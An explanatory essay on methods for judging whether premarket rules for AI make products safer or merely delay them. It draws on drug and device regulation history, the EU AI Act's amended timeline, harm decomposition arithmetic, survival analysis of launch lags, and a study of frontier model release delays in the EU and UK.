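# Measuring whether stricter premarket rules for AI reduce harm or only delay deployment

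## What premarket rules do and why their effect is hard to measure

A premarket (or ex ante) rule is a requirement that a developer must meet before selling or releasing a product. For example, a company that wants to sell a prescription drug must first run trials, send the results to a public agency and wait for permission. A post-market (or ex post) rule applies after release. Examples include incident reporting, liability for damage, and recalls, which correct or remove products already on the market. Most industries are subject to both kinds of rule, and governments are now writing both for artificial intelligence.

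Supporters of premarket rules argue that some harms are irreversible and that a recall comes only after the first injuries. Opponents argue that every check takes time, during which people go without the product. A single rule can both prevent harm and delay access. If reported harm falls after a government introduces one, products may have become safer, or fewer people may have been using them. The methods for distinguishing these explanations come mostly from research on drugs and medical devices, where premarket rules are decades old.

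### The two errors of a gatekeeper

A premarket reviewer can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a good one. For a given amount of evidence, a stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common. More evidence reduces both errors, but gathering it takes time, and delaying a good product is itself a loss.

The harm from approving a dangerous drug tends to be visible. Patients fall ill, doctors publish case reports, lawyers sue, and legislators ask which official signed the approval. When a patient dies because a useful drug arrived two years late, the death appears to be due to the disease, and the family has no reason to connect it to a regulator. Officials have a reason to lean towards caution because they are blamed for approving harmful drugs but hardly ever for delaying useful ones. This does not show that any particular agency is too cautious, since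 companies push for faster approval and know exactly what a month of delay costs them.

The harm caused by delay is sometimes visible, and the harm caused by an admitted product is sometimes hidden. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand faster access to experimental drugs, which drew attention to the harm caused by waiting. The painkiller Vioxx, on sale in the US from 1999, raised the risk of heart attack, which is so common that no single doctor would have suspected the pill. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a controlled trial showed the increased risk. Much of the harm from AI is likely to be hard to notice in the same way. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant.

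### Thalidomide and the drug lag

The modern debate goes back to thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957 and that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe limb defects in roughly 10,000 children. The US largely avoided these injuries because Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer handling the application, kept asking for better safety data until the drug was withdrawn in Europe.

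Kelsey did this under the old law. A 1938 statute already required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect automatically after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. Congress responded to the scandal with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which ended automatic approval and required companies to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked. This proof of effectiveness was the law's main new requirement, even though the scandal that built support for the law was about safety. That mismatch has fed the argument ever since, because companies had to meet the new requirement for every drug, including the safe ones.

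Within a decade of the 1962 amendments, the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many new medicines reached patients in Britain before patients in the US, a gap that became known as the drug lag. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the amendments had cost patients more than they saved. Defenders of the FDA replied that the flow of new drugs had begun to shrink before 1962, and that some of the missing drugs were no loss. Britain had also set up a drug safety committee after thalidomide, so Wardell was comparing stricter rules with lighter ones, not with an absence of rules. Much of the dispute was about what would have happened to American medicine if Congress had done nothing.

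### Approval routes for drugs and devices

Under the system that grew out of the 1962 drug amendments, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the US first tests it in the laboratory and in animals, then asks the FDA for permission to begin human trials. Trials usually run through three phases, from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits the full record to the FDA, whose staff decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Any of these stages can add delay, and the FDA's review time is often the smaller part of it.

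Premarket rules for medical devices followed in 1976 and are stricter for riskier devices. Most devices that need review take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (its predicate), usually without a clinical trial. The riskiest devices, such as heart valves, need premarket approval (PMA), in which the maker must show with evidence about the device itself, normally including clinical data, that it is reasonably safe and effective. A third route, De Novo, is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate.

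A device's route to market also affects its maker's liability after release. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval bars many state-law damages claims against a device's maker. Clearance under 510(k), the less strict route, generally does not. A researcher who compares the two routes may therefore attribute to stricter review an effect that came from the difference in liability.

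In Europe, a device instead needs a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU law. Makers of the simplest devices assess their own products. Riskier devices need a review of the manufacturer's documentation by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority designates and the manufacturer pays. For decades, makers had to show that a device was safe and performed as intended, but not that patients did better with it. Many devices therefore went on sale in Europe before the US, and researchers have used this gap much as Wardell used British drugs. An EU regulation has required more clinical evidence since May 2021.

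### What counts as a premarket rule for AI

Some AI products must already pass these older premarket checks. The FDA treats software that analyzes a scan or flags a dangerous heart rhythm as a medical device, and has cleared most AI devices through the 510(k) route. In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and then deploy driverless cars, and further permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The department can also suspend its permits once the cars are on the road, as it did with Cruise in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

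The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest attempt at a premarket rule written for AI itself. It bans a few practices, requires chatbot makers to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and applies its main pre-release duties only to high-risk AI systems. These are either stand-alone systems in fields listed in Annex III of the Act or AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Annex III fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

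Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these assessments involve no outside examiner. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a summary of the provision, providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics must use "internal control", with no notified body. Under the legal text, reprinted in DATUREX's *Annex VI*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after release match that documentation. A maker of biometric systems may do the same if it has fully applied recognised technical standards, and otherwise needs a notified body.

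Because providers assess their own hiring tools, no official holds a tool back. Any delay comes from the provider, which may be writing the documents, fixing problems the check finds, waiting for legal certainty, or deciding that the European market isn't worth the trouble. Whether a harmful tool gets through depends on how honestly the provider assesses it and how often authorities check after release. A provider may even conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so falls outside the high-risk category, despite being in a listed field. It must document that judgement before release and register the system in an EU database.

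The dates when the EU AI Act's duties start to apply matter for measuring its effect, and some of them changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the dates for general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the new dates.

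| What starts | Original date | Date since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models fall somewhere between premarket and post-market regulation, because they impose duties on providers without requiring prior approval. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers must keep documentation for authorities and for firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale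 risks, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

The high-risk duties were delayed because the means of complying with them were not ready. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed their August 2025 target for the technical standards, which the European Commission calls voluntary but decisive for legal certainty. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that the Act needs. *Digital omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes the Commission's first proposal. Stand-alone systems would have come under the rules six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and AI inside products after twelve months. The two dates now in force would have been only the latest possible start dates. The final law drops the trigger and fixes the dates, which also helps anyone planning a study around them.

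Even a fixed date does not bring the whole market under the rule at once. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the EU market before its compliance date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model also qualify for the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company with a nearly finished product therefore has a reason to release it before the deadline, so the rule can change behaviour before it legally applies to anyone.

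In the United States, comparable premarket rules for general AI models are still proposals. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They compare it with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and the revised FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal safety standards. In their reading, MONITOR in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the "before" period in a before-and-after study of the bill would already include informal controls on release.

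*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses a proposed US framework with a weaker design. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing office, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. The institute objects that this review would constrain developers only to the extent that the office had the staff and tools to keep up. The 1938 drug law also let companies go ahead if the FDA missed its deadline, but the FDA could at least object.

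### The counterfactual and selection

Even with good records for one of these rules, a researcher can't tell whether it made products safer just by comparing injury rates between strictly and less strictly reviewed products. In the US, a pacemaker needs premarket approval, while a blood-pressure cuff goes through the less strict 510(k) route. Suppose pacemakers seriously injure 20 of every 10,000 patients in a year and cuffs injure 2 (invented numbers). This difference doesn't show that strict review causes injuries, because a pacemaker sits in the chest with a wire into the heart and was already the more dangerous product before the FDA reviewed it. This problem is called selection, which means that the compared products differed before the rule was applied to them.

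The right comparison is with the injuries that the same pacemakers would have caused under the lighter route. This is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe it, because each pacemaker went through one route only, and a study has to estimate it from something else. Say that it is 30 per 10,000. The difference between the two products then splits into two parts:

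20 − 2 = (20 − 30) + (30 − 2)

The researcher can see only the left side, 18 extra injuries. On the right, the first bracket is the rule's effect, 10 injuries prevented, and the second is selection, 28 injuries unrelated to the review.

Tracking pacemakers alone over time does not solve the problem. Suppose they injured 50 patients per 10,000 in the year before the strict route began and 20 per 10,000 some years later. The rule appears to have prevented 30 injuries per 10,000. But batteries improved and surgeons gained practice in the meantime, and suppose those changes alone would have lowered the figure to 30. The rule then prevented 10 injuries per 10,000, though careless readings of accurate records could suggest that it prevented 30 or caused 18.

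Selection bias can also make a rule look more effective than it is. More than 180 organisations have signed the European Commission's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. Early signers may well be organisations that already labelled their output. If so, comparing them with the rest would overstate the code's effect.

Measuring delay also requires estimating when a developer would have launched without the rule. If a product launches late, researchers can at least check when it went on sale in other countries. But if a developer abandoned a product because of the rule, it has no launch date anywhere and no users who could report having missed it.

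## Separating safer products from fewer users

People who ask whether a rule reduces harm may want to know whether each use of the product became safer, whether fewer people got hurt in total, or whether the public is better off after counting the benefits it lost. A premarket rule can change harm in several ways, only some of which make products safer, so it can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Researchers therefore have to choose one before they collect data.

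### How a rule can change harm

Premarket rules can reduce harm most directly by keeping bad products off the market. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, examined 302 applications, first submitted between 2000 and 2012, for drugs never before sold in the US. The FDA approved 151 at the first attempt and 71 after at least one resubmission, and had not approved the other 80 by mid-2013. Of the drugs that failed at first, 11 had a higher death rate in trials than the comparison treatment, and none of these later won approval. Some of those differences may have been due to chance, but the refusals probably saved lives.

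Danger was less of a factor in most of the blocking. Safety problems were about as common among the drugs that never won approval (54%) as among those that won it late (52%), but weak evidence of effectiveness was more common among the never-approved drugs (76% against 39%). Keeping an ineffective drug away from patients can benefit them, but that benefit will hardly show up in a count of injuries.

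A rule can also lead a developer to fix a product before release. When the FDA turns down a drug application, it sends a letter listing the deficiencies, and according to its *Complete Response Letters* database, the letter may also recommend how to address them. In 24 of the 151 first-time failures, the FDA was unsure about the right dose. A company that responds by finding a lower dose that still works ends up with a safer drug. Other companies had to supply missing studies, which may leave the drug unchanged. The median wait from first refusal to approval was 435 days, but the length of a wait doesn't show whether the company was improving the drug or only supplying studies.

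Blocking or fixing a harmful product depends on tests that can find the harm before release. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, a 2025 paper, argues that such tests fail for general-purpose models, because the models' harms depend on how customers modify them and on the organisation and people using them. Its example is a vetoed state bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. The objection is weaker for a hiring tool, because the provider knows its purpose in advance.

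Reviews can also inform buyers. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) describes AI as a "credence good", whose quality a consumer cannot know before buying. A trustworthy certificate would steer buyers towards better products and so lower the average harm rate. The rule might also increase use by reassuring people who would otherwise have stayed away.

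Other effects reduce use, either temporarily by delaying a product or permanently by deterring its developers altogether. Deterrence is hard to detect even in good records. Of the 151 drugs that the FDA first turned down, companies had not resubmitted 64 for the same use by mid-2013. Some may have been hopeless, and others may have been decent drugs that would not have earned back the cost of another trial. Drugs that companies never submitted do not appear in the data.

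Finally, people who cannot get a product often use something else, as the US e-cigarette market shows. US law requires FDA authorisation before e-cigarettes can be sold. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised 45 e-cigarette products, while shops sold more than 6,000 without authorisation, according to Ali, Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Directory Laws, Sales, and Product Availability From 3 Early-Adopting US States*. In November 2023 Louisiana began to allow only products on a state list. Ali and colleagues compared it with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same trend beforehand. By July 2024 sales, measured in nicotine, were 63% lower than in the comparison states. By April 2025 the gap had closed, and unlisted products still made up about half of sales, although the number of different products in shops remained 48% lower. Counting only products would therefore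 miss the recovery in nicotine sales.

When a rule takes a product off the market, its users can switch to a more harmful one. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared six states that restricted flavoured e-cigarettes around 2020 with states that did not. In 2022, e-cigarette use among 18- to 24-year-olds in the six states was 6.7 percentage points lower than the trend elsewhere predicted, but cigarette smoking was 2.7 points higher. Smoking fell in both groups of states, but more slowly in those with restrictions. These were sales restrictions rather than premarket reviews, but a review that keeps a product off the market leaves its users with the same alternatives.

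Some users evade the rule. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the ban increased the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. They also tracked software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no clear drop. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated an 8.7% loss of productivity, using only the first week of the ban because evasion would weaken the estimate. Assuming that Italians had stopped using ChatGPT would therefore overstate the fall in exposure.

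### Splitting the change in harm

To separate safer products from fewer users, start with the fact that total harm (H) is exposure (E, the number of uses) times the harm rate (r, the harms per use):

H = E × r

Let the subscript 0 stand for the world without the rule and 1 for the world with it. The change in harm is

H₁ − H₀ = E₁r₁ − E₀r₀

Adding and subtracting r₀E₁, which changes nothing, lets us regroup the right-hand side:

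H₁ − H₀ = r₀(E₁ − E₀) + E₁(r₁ − r₀)

The exposure effect, r₀(E₁ − E₀), is the change in harm caused by the change in use, with the harm rate held at its old level. The safety effect, E₁(r₁ − r₀), is the change in harm caused by the change in the harm rate, with use held at its new level.

Suppose that without the rule people would use a product 1,000,000 times in its first year, with 20 harms per 100,000 uses, or 200 harms in total. The rule delays launch by six months, which halves first-year use to 500,000, and the developer uses the time to lower the rate to 15 per 100,000. The total is then 75 harms, 125 fewer than without the rule.

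- Exposure effect: 500,000 fewer uses at 20 per 100,000 is 100 fewer harms.
- Safety effect: 500,000 remaining uses at 5 fewer per 100,000 is 25 fewer harms.

A press release could truthfully report that harm fell by 63%, even though four-fifths of the fall came from people not having the product.

The same arithmetic can also show that reduced use explains little of a drop in harm. US road deaths fell from 41,259 in 2007 to 32,479 in 2011, during a deep recession, but a National Academies Press report on why road deaths dropped in those years found that miles driven fell only about 2%. The formula therefore attributes roughly 800 of the 8,780 fewer deaths to less driving and 8,000 to a lower death rate per mile. It doesn't show whether any rule caused the change.

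Often nobody has counted how much a product is used, but injuries that a safety rule cannot prevent can help show whether use fell. In *Effects of Bicycle Helmet Laws on Children's Injuries*, Chatterji and Markowitz (2013) used records from 141 US hospitals to estimate that helmet laws cut children's cycling head injuries by about 13%. Cycling injuries to other parts of the body, which a helmet cannot prevent, fell by about 9%. If less cycling explained all of that 9%, head injuries per ride fell by only about 4% (0.87 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 0.96). Chatterji and Markowitz acknowledge that more careful riding could also explain the fall in other injuries. But injuries from skateboards, skates and scooters rose by 11%, which suggests that some children had switched. Across cycling and these sports together, head injuries fell by about 6%, too small a drop to distinguish from zero.

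Laws can also reduce exposure less than this. In Canada, *Do 'All-Age' Bicycle Helmet Laws Work?* found that laws covering everyone raised helmet use by 50 to 190% with only modest reductions in cycling. The effect on exposure therefore has to be measured each time, and the comparison with other injuries can be adapted to AI. For a hiring tool, password-reset requests might serve the same purpose, since a rule about bias should change them only by changing how many people use the tool.

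### Weights, time windows and mixed uses

The split is not unique. We could have added and subtracted r₁E₀ instead, which gives

H₁ − H₀ = r₁(E₁ − E₀) + E₀(r₁ − r₀)

The exposure effect is now 75 fewer harms and the safety effect is 50. The total is still 125, but the rule appears to contribute twice as much to safety. The two versions differ by 25 harms, which either the drop in use or the safer design would have prevented on its own.

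Demographers have long faced this problem when comparing death rates. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) describes a method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955, which averages the weights of the two groups. Here that gives 87.5 for exposure and 37.5 for safety. Another version of Kitagawa's method reports the overlap separately, giving 100 for exposure and 50 for safety, minus the 25 counted twice.

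Each of these splits is valid, so a study should first report the underlying ratios, which don't depend on a choice of weights. Here, use fell by 50% and the harm rate fell by 25%. If the study also splits the count, it should give both versions and explain what each one measures. Weighting by E₁ gives the number of injuries the safer design prevented among people who actually used the product, while weighting by E₀ gives the number it would have prevented if nobody had lost access.

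The length of the study can matter even more than the weights. Over five years, at 1,000,000 uses a year, the six-month delay removes a tenth of the product's use, compared with half in a one-year study. Harm falls from 1,000 to 675. Of the 325 fewer harms, 100 come from less use and 225 from the safer product. The safety effect is therefore 69% of the total, up from 20% in the one-year study, although the rule and the product are the same. A study that stops after a year can make a premarket rule look as if it only delays deployment, even when it also makes the product safer.

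The average harm rate can also fall without any use becoming safer. Suppose that 900,000 of the original million uses are routine, with 10 harms per 100,000, and 100,000 are difficult cases, with 110 per 100,000. The average is still 20. To get through review, the developer drops the difficult cases. The average rate halves to 10, and the formula gives a safety effect of 90 fewer harms, even though the remaining uses are as risky as before. Doing the split separately for routine and difficult cases correctly attributes all 110 fewer harms to less use. Kitagawa's method addressed this kind of problem, since one population can have a higher death rate than another merely because it is older.

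### Choosing the outcome

The harm rate, total harm and net benefit can move in different directions. Suppose the product also prevents injuries, and that these are as serious as the ones it causes. The table uses invented numbers to show the first year under two assumptions about how many injuries the product prevents.

| | Uses | Harms per 100,000 | Total harm | Net injuries prevented, if it prevents 30 per 100,000 | Net injuries prevented, if it prevents 10 per 100,000 |
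|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000,000 | 20 | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| Delay only | 500,000 | 20 | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Delay and a safer product | 500,000 | 15 | 75 | 75 | −25 |
| Safer product that wins more users | 1,500,000 | 15 | 225 | 225 | −75 |

If the product prevents 30 injuries per 100,000 uses, delay alone halves both total harm and the good the product does. A certificate that attracts more users raises total harm to 225 but more than doubles the net benefit. Ranking the two rules by total harm alone would put them in the wrong order.

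Some researchers defend using total harm, though. Richter and colleagues, quoted in a National Academies Press report on road safety, objected in 2001 to judging safety by deaths per mile. They argued that such rates implicitly trade lives against time saved, and that comparing rates within one mode of travel hides the option of moving people to safer public transport. AI raises the same problem, because the harm rate of a hiring tool doesn't show whether human recruiters would do less harm.

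For the same reason, total harm should include harm from substitutes. In the worked example, suppose people waiting for the new product turn to an older one for those 500,000 uses, and it causes 30 injuries per 100,000 uses. They suffer 150 injuries, which brings the total for both products to 225, compared with 200 without the rule. The public is worse off even though harm from the regulated product has fallen by 63%.

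Net benefit matters most for deciding whether to keep a rule, but it is the hardest outcome to measure because it requires putting a value on the benefits that users lose. *Head injuries and bicycle helmet laws*, which discusses Australia's law, cites an estimate that the benefits of cycling outweigh the hazards by 20 to 1, even without a helmet. If that is even roughly right, a law that mainly discouraged cycling could have reduced injuries and still damaged public health.

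Compliance is much easier to count than any of these, but it is a poor substitute for them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that documents its product up to the required minimum and separately decides how much to spend on reducing harm. In the paper's example, expected harm is 0.37 when customers would find it hard to switch vendors and 0.27 when switching is easier, with identical documentation. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows why a regulator cannot tell from completed assessments how the harm rate changed.

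### What each side would need to find

Defenders of a strict rule need to show that the harm rate for the same kinds of use is lower than it would have been without the rule. A fall in total harm isn't enough, because it could result from fewer people using the products. Critics need to show that the rule delayed products and left the harm rate unchanged.

Critics also need an estimate precise enough to rule out a worthwhile improvement. With only 50,000 uses, a fall from 20 to 15 injuries per 100,000 uses means 7.5 expected injuries instead of 10. Chance could easily hide that difference, so a finding of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that the rule had no effect. It is also quite possible that both sides are right, and a rule delays products and makes them safer. The dispute is then about whether the improvement was worth the wait.

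Defenders of stricter rules can reply that delay prevents harm when a product is harmful on balance, even if the harm rate does not change. In the last column of the table, the product causes more injuries than it prevents, and delay alone cuts the net loss from 100 to 50. Thalidomide is a real example. Kelsey's requests for more data kept the drug off the US market until evidence of harm arrived from countries that had adopted it earlier. The requests did not make the drug safer for pregnant women, so almost all of the benefit was an exposure effect.

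I think this reply is correct but incomplete. A premarket rule delays good products along with bad ones, so its defenders have to show that the harm avoided from the bad ones exceeds the benefits lost from the good ones. To keep a faulty product off the market, the delay also has to last until somebody discovers the fault. A six-month delay to Vioxx in 1999 would have cut its five years on the US market by only about a tenth if the trial that exposed its risk had still ended in 2004.

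## Measuring how much delay a rule causes

To work out how much use a rule prevented, a researcher needs to know when each product would have gone on sale without it. Researchers usually take that date from a reference market, another country where the rule does not apply. The launch lag is the difference between a product's launch dates there and in the regulated market, and the drug lag is the oldest example. Researchers must also count the products that never launched in the regulated market and decide how much of the gap the rule caused.

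### Choosing a reference market and dating a launch

*PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009) cites research on drugs introduced from 1977 to 1987, which found that Britain led the US by 27.7 months overall. The gap was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 2.9 years for cancer drugs, so the overall figure greatly understates the delay for Americans with lung disease. It could also change from year to year just because companies introduced more drugs of one kind.

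A lag compares two complete routes to market, so it differs from the time a regulator spends on a review. In the 1980s and early 1990s the FDA took about 31 months on average to review a new drug, which was longer than the lag between the US and Britain. The lag could be shorter than the review because British officials also reviewed drugs and companies chose where to apply first. A lag can shrink because the home regulator became faster or because the foreign one became slower.

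Olson studied a simpler outcome, whether a drug launched first in the US. A 1992 law, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to review deadlines. Among drugs approved from 1990 to 2001, Olson estimated that faster reviews raised the likelihood of a first launch in the US by 14%. Measuring this outcome takes less data than measuring the lag between launches but tells us less, because a drug that launches in the US a week after Germany is counted the same as one that launches five years after.

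A rule can also change launch dates in the reference market. If a developer holds back a product worldwide until its European paperwork is ready, the measured lag is zero even though everyone has waited. The reference market may also have its own restrictions. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled them worldwide. Americans and Europeans lost access at the same time, so comparing the two markets would show no gap.

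One product can have several launch dates. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached EU users of its web app 71 days after US users, but software developers in both places could build on the model from the same day. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, arrived in the EU nine months after the US, and then in only eight member states, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. A researcher could date that launch by the first member state, by the last, or by the day when half of the EU's population had access. The researcher should choose a definition before collecting the dates, because choosing afterwards makes it easy to pick one that gives a long or a short lag.

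Comparing launch dates misses products that were abandoned before they launched in any country. Servy, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges*, describe their cancelled trial, APPRISE, which would have followed 800 arthritis patients for a year. An algorithm would have used activity trackers to spot flare-ups and schedule appointments. In a pilot with 174 patients, it had identified weeks with flare-ups with a sensitivity and specificity above 94%. Servy and colleagues abandoned the trial because of technical difficulties and new rules that required almost as much documentation for permission to run it as for the final CE mark. To find such cases, researchers have to check earlier records, such as trial registries and lists of research grants.

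### Products that have not launched yet

Some products that have launched in the reference market may still be missing from the regulated one when the study ends. They have no measured lag to average, but leaving them out can reverse the result.

Suppose ten products launch in the reference market and researchers follow each for 24 months. Without a rule, the products would reach the other market after 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 20 months. The rule leads the developers of the four slowest products to give up on that market and does not change the timing of the other six.

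| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Products launched within 24 months | 10 | 6 |
| Average lag, launched products only | 8 months | 4 months |
| Average time without the product during the 24 months, all ten | 8 months | 12 months |

The rule deprived users of four products and raised the average time they went without from 8 months to 12, but it seems to have halved the delay if only launched products are counted. The 12-month average is too low because it assumes that the four missing products arrive on the last day of the study. The median would not reveal the problem either, because half of the products have launched by month six in both cases.

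Survival analysis is a set of methods for this kind of data. Medical researchers developed them to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. Here the wait runs from a product's launch in the reference market to its launch in the regulated one. If the study ends before the second launch, the observation is censored, meaning the researcher knows only that the wait is longer than the time observed.

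The standard estimate, called Kaplan–Meier, uses each product for as long as anyone observed it. At every launch date, it multiplies the share of products still waiting by

1 − d/n

where d is the number of products launching on that date and n is the number still waiting and under observation just before it. Suppose that three of ten products launch after one month, which leaves 70% waiting. Two of the others are so new that the study ends when they have waited only two months. In month three, one of the remaining five launches, so the share still waiting falls to 0.7 × (1 − 1/5) = 56%. Dropping the two new products altogether would have given 50%, and assuming that they were still waiting in month three would have given 60%.

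The calculation assumes that censored products would have launched at about the same rate as those still under observation. This is plausible for a recent product but wrong for a cancelled one. In the ten-product example, suppose that the developers of the four missing products cancel them in month five and a researcher records them as censored. Only two products then remain under observation. When both launch, the estimated share still waiting drops to zero, as if all ten had launched by month eight. Cancelled products should therefore stay in the count as not launched.

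Survival analysis can also compare two groups. The hazard is the chance that a product still waiting will launch in the next short period, such as a month, so a higher hazard means a shorter wait for users. The hazard ratio is the hazard in the regulated group divided by the hazard in the comparison group. If 20% of the waiting products launch each month without the rule and 10% launch with it, the ratio is 0.5. After six months, 26% of products are still waiting without the rule (0.8⁶) and 53% with it (0.9⁶).

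Researchers often estimate this ratio with a model that the statistician David Cox published in 1972, which can also adjust for differences such as a developer's size. The basic Cox model assumes that the ratio stays the same over time, but premarket rules are likely to break that assumption. If a review takes six months, nothing launches during those months and many products may launch soon after, so a single ratio would hide the difference between the two periods. A study should therefore also report the share of products launched within, say, 6, 12 and 24 months.

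### GovAI's study of AI model releases

The largest count of AI launch delays is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI found that, compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

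These shares don't measure how much access people lost, because they count a week's delay the same as a permanent absence, and a minor update the same as a company's best model. GovAI partly addressed this by tracking whichever model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests of AI ability. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model, and the EU waited only once, when the Claude 3 Opus web app was missing for 71 days. People who wanted the best available chatbot therefore lost much less than a reader might infer from the 11% share.

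Delays also became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or UK. GovAI suggests that the companies had become more commercial, with better compliance teams and more reason to sell everywhere, or that regulators had clarified how privacy law applies to language models. But in 2026 the companies also released several models, including Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. These models have no public launch dates to compare, so fewer recorded delays do not necessarily mean that Europeans had access to everything Americans did.

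GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases. This total appears to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68, so a model held back in both would count twice. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 cases and something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, in nine. The other three cases fall in neither group. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text products.

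In the EU, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has a similar one. Neither requires an official to approve a chatbot before release, as premarket rules do for drugs, although companies must assess the privacy risks of some data uses before they begin. Most of the delay that GovAI recorded therefore comes from laws that regulators mainly enforce after the fact. Any study of the AI Act has to subtract this existing delay before attributing the rest to the new rules.

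GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but its data were poorly suited to detecting such delays. The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten of the 96 months in the dataset, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement might create barriers later, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026). The dataset also covers only general-purpose models from four large companies, so it provides little evidence about a small firm selling hiring software.

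### Attributing a delay to a cause

GovAI worked out the causes of delays from public sources, and much of the public information about a late launch comes from the company itself. Blaming a law lets a company avoid admitting that its product wasn't ready, and it puts pressure on lawmakers. CEPA, a think tank, reported that many European policymakers believed companies were slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies insisted that they were being prudent. The bias can also run the other way, since a company in talks with a regulator may prefer to cite "product readiness" in public.

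In a few cases, the regulator's statements make the cause of a delay clearer. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, and with it the European launch of its assistant. The Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, had asked for the delay on behalf of other European authorities and publicly welcomed the pause, according to Tech Monitor's *Privacy concerns prompt cancellation of Meta AI European launch*. Meta did not think the pause was a good thing, but it agreed with the regulator about the cause.

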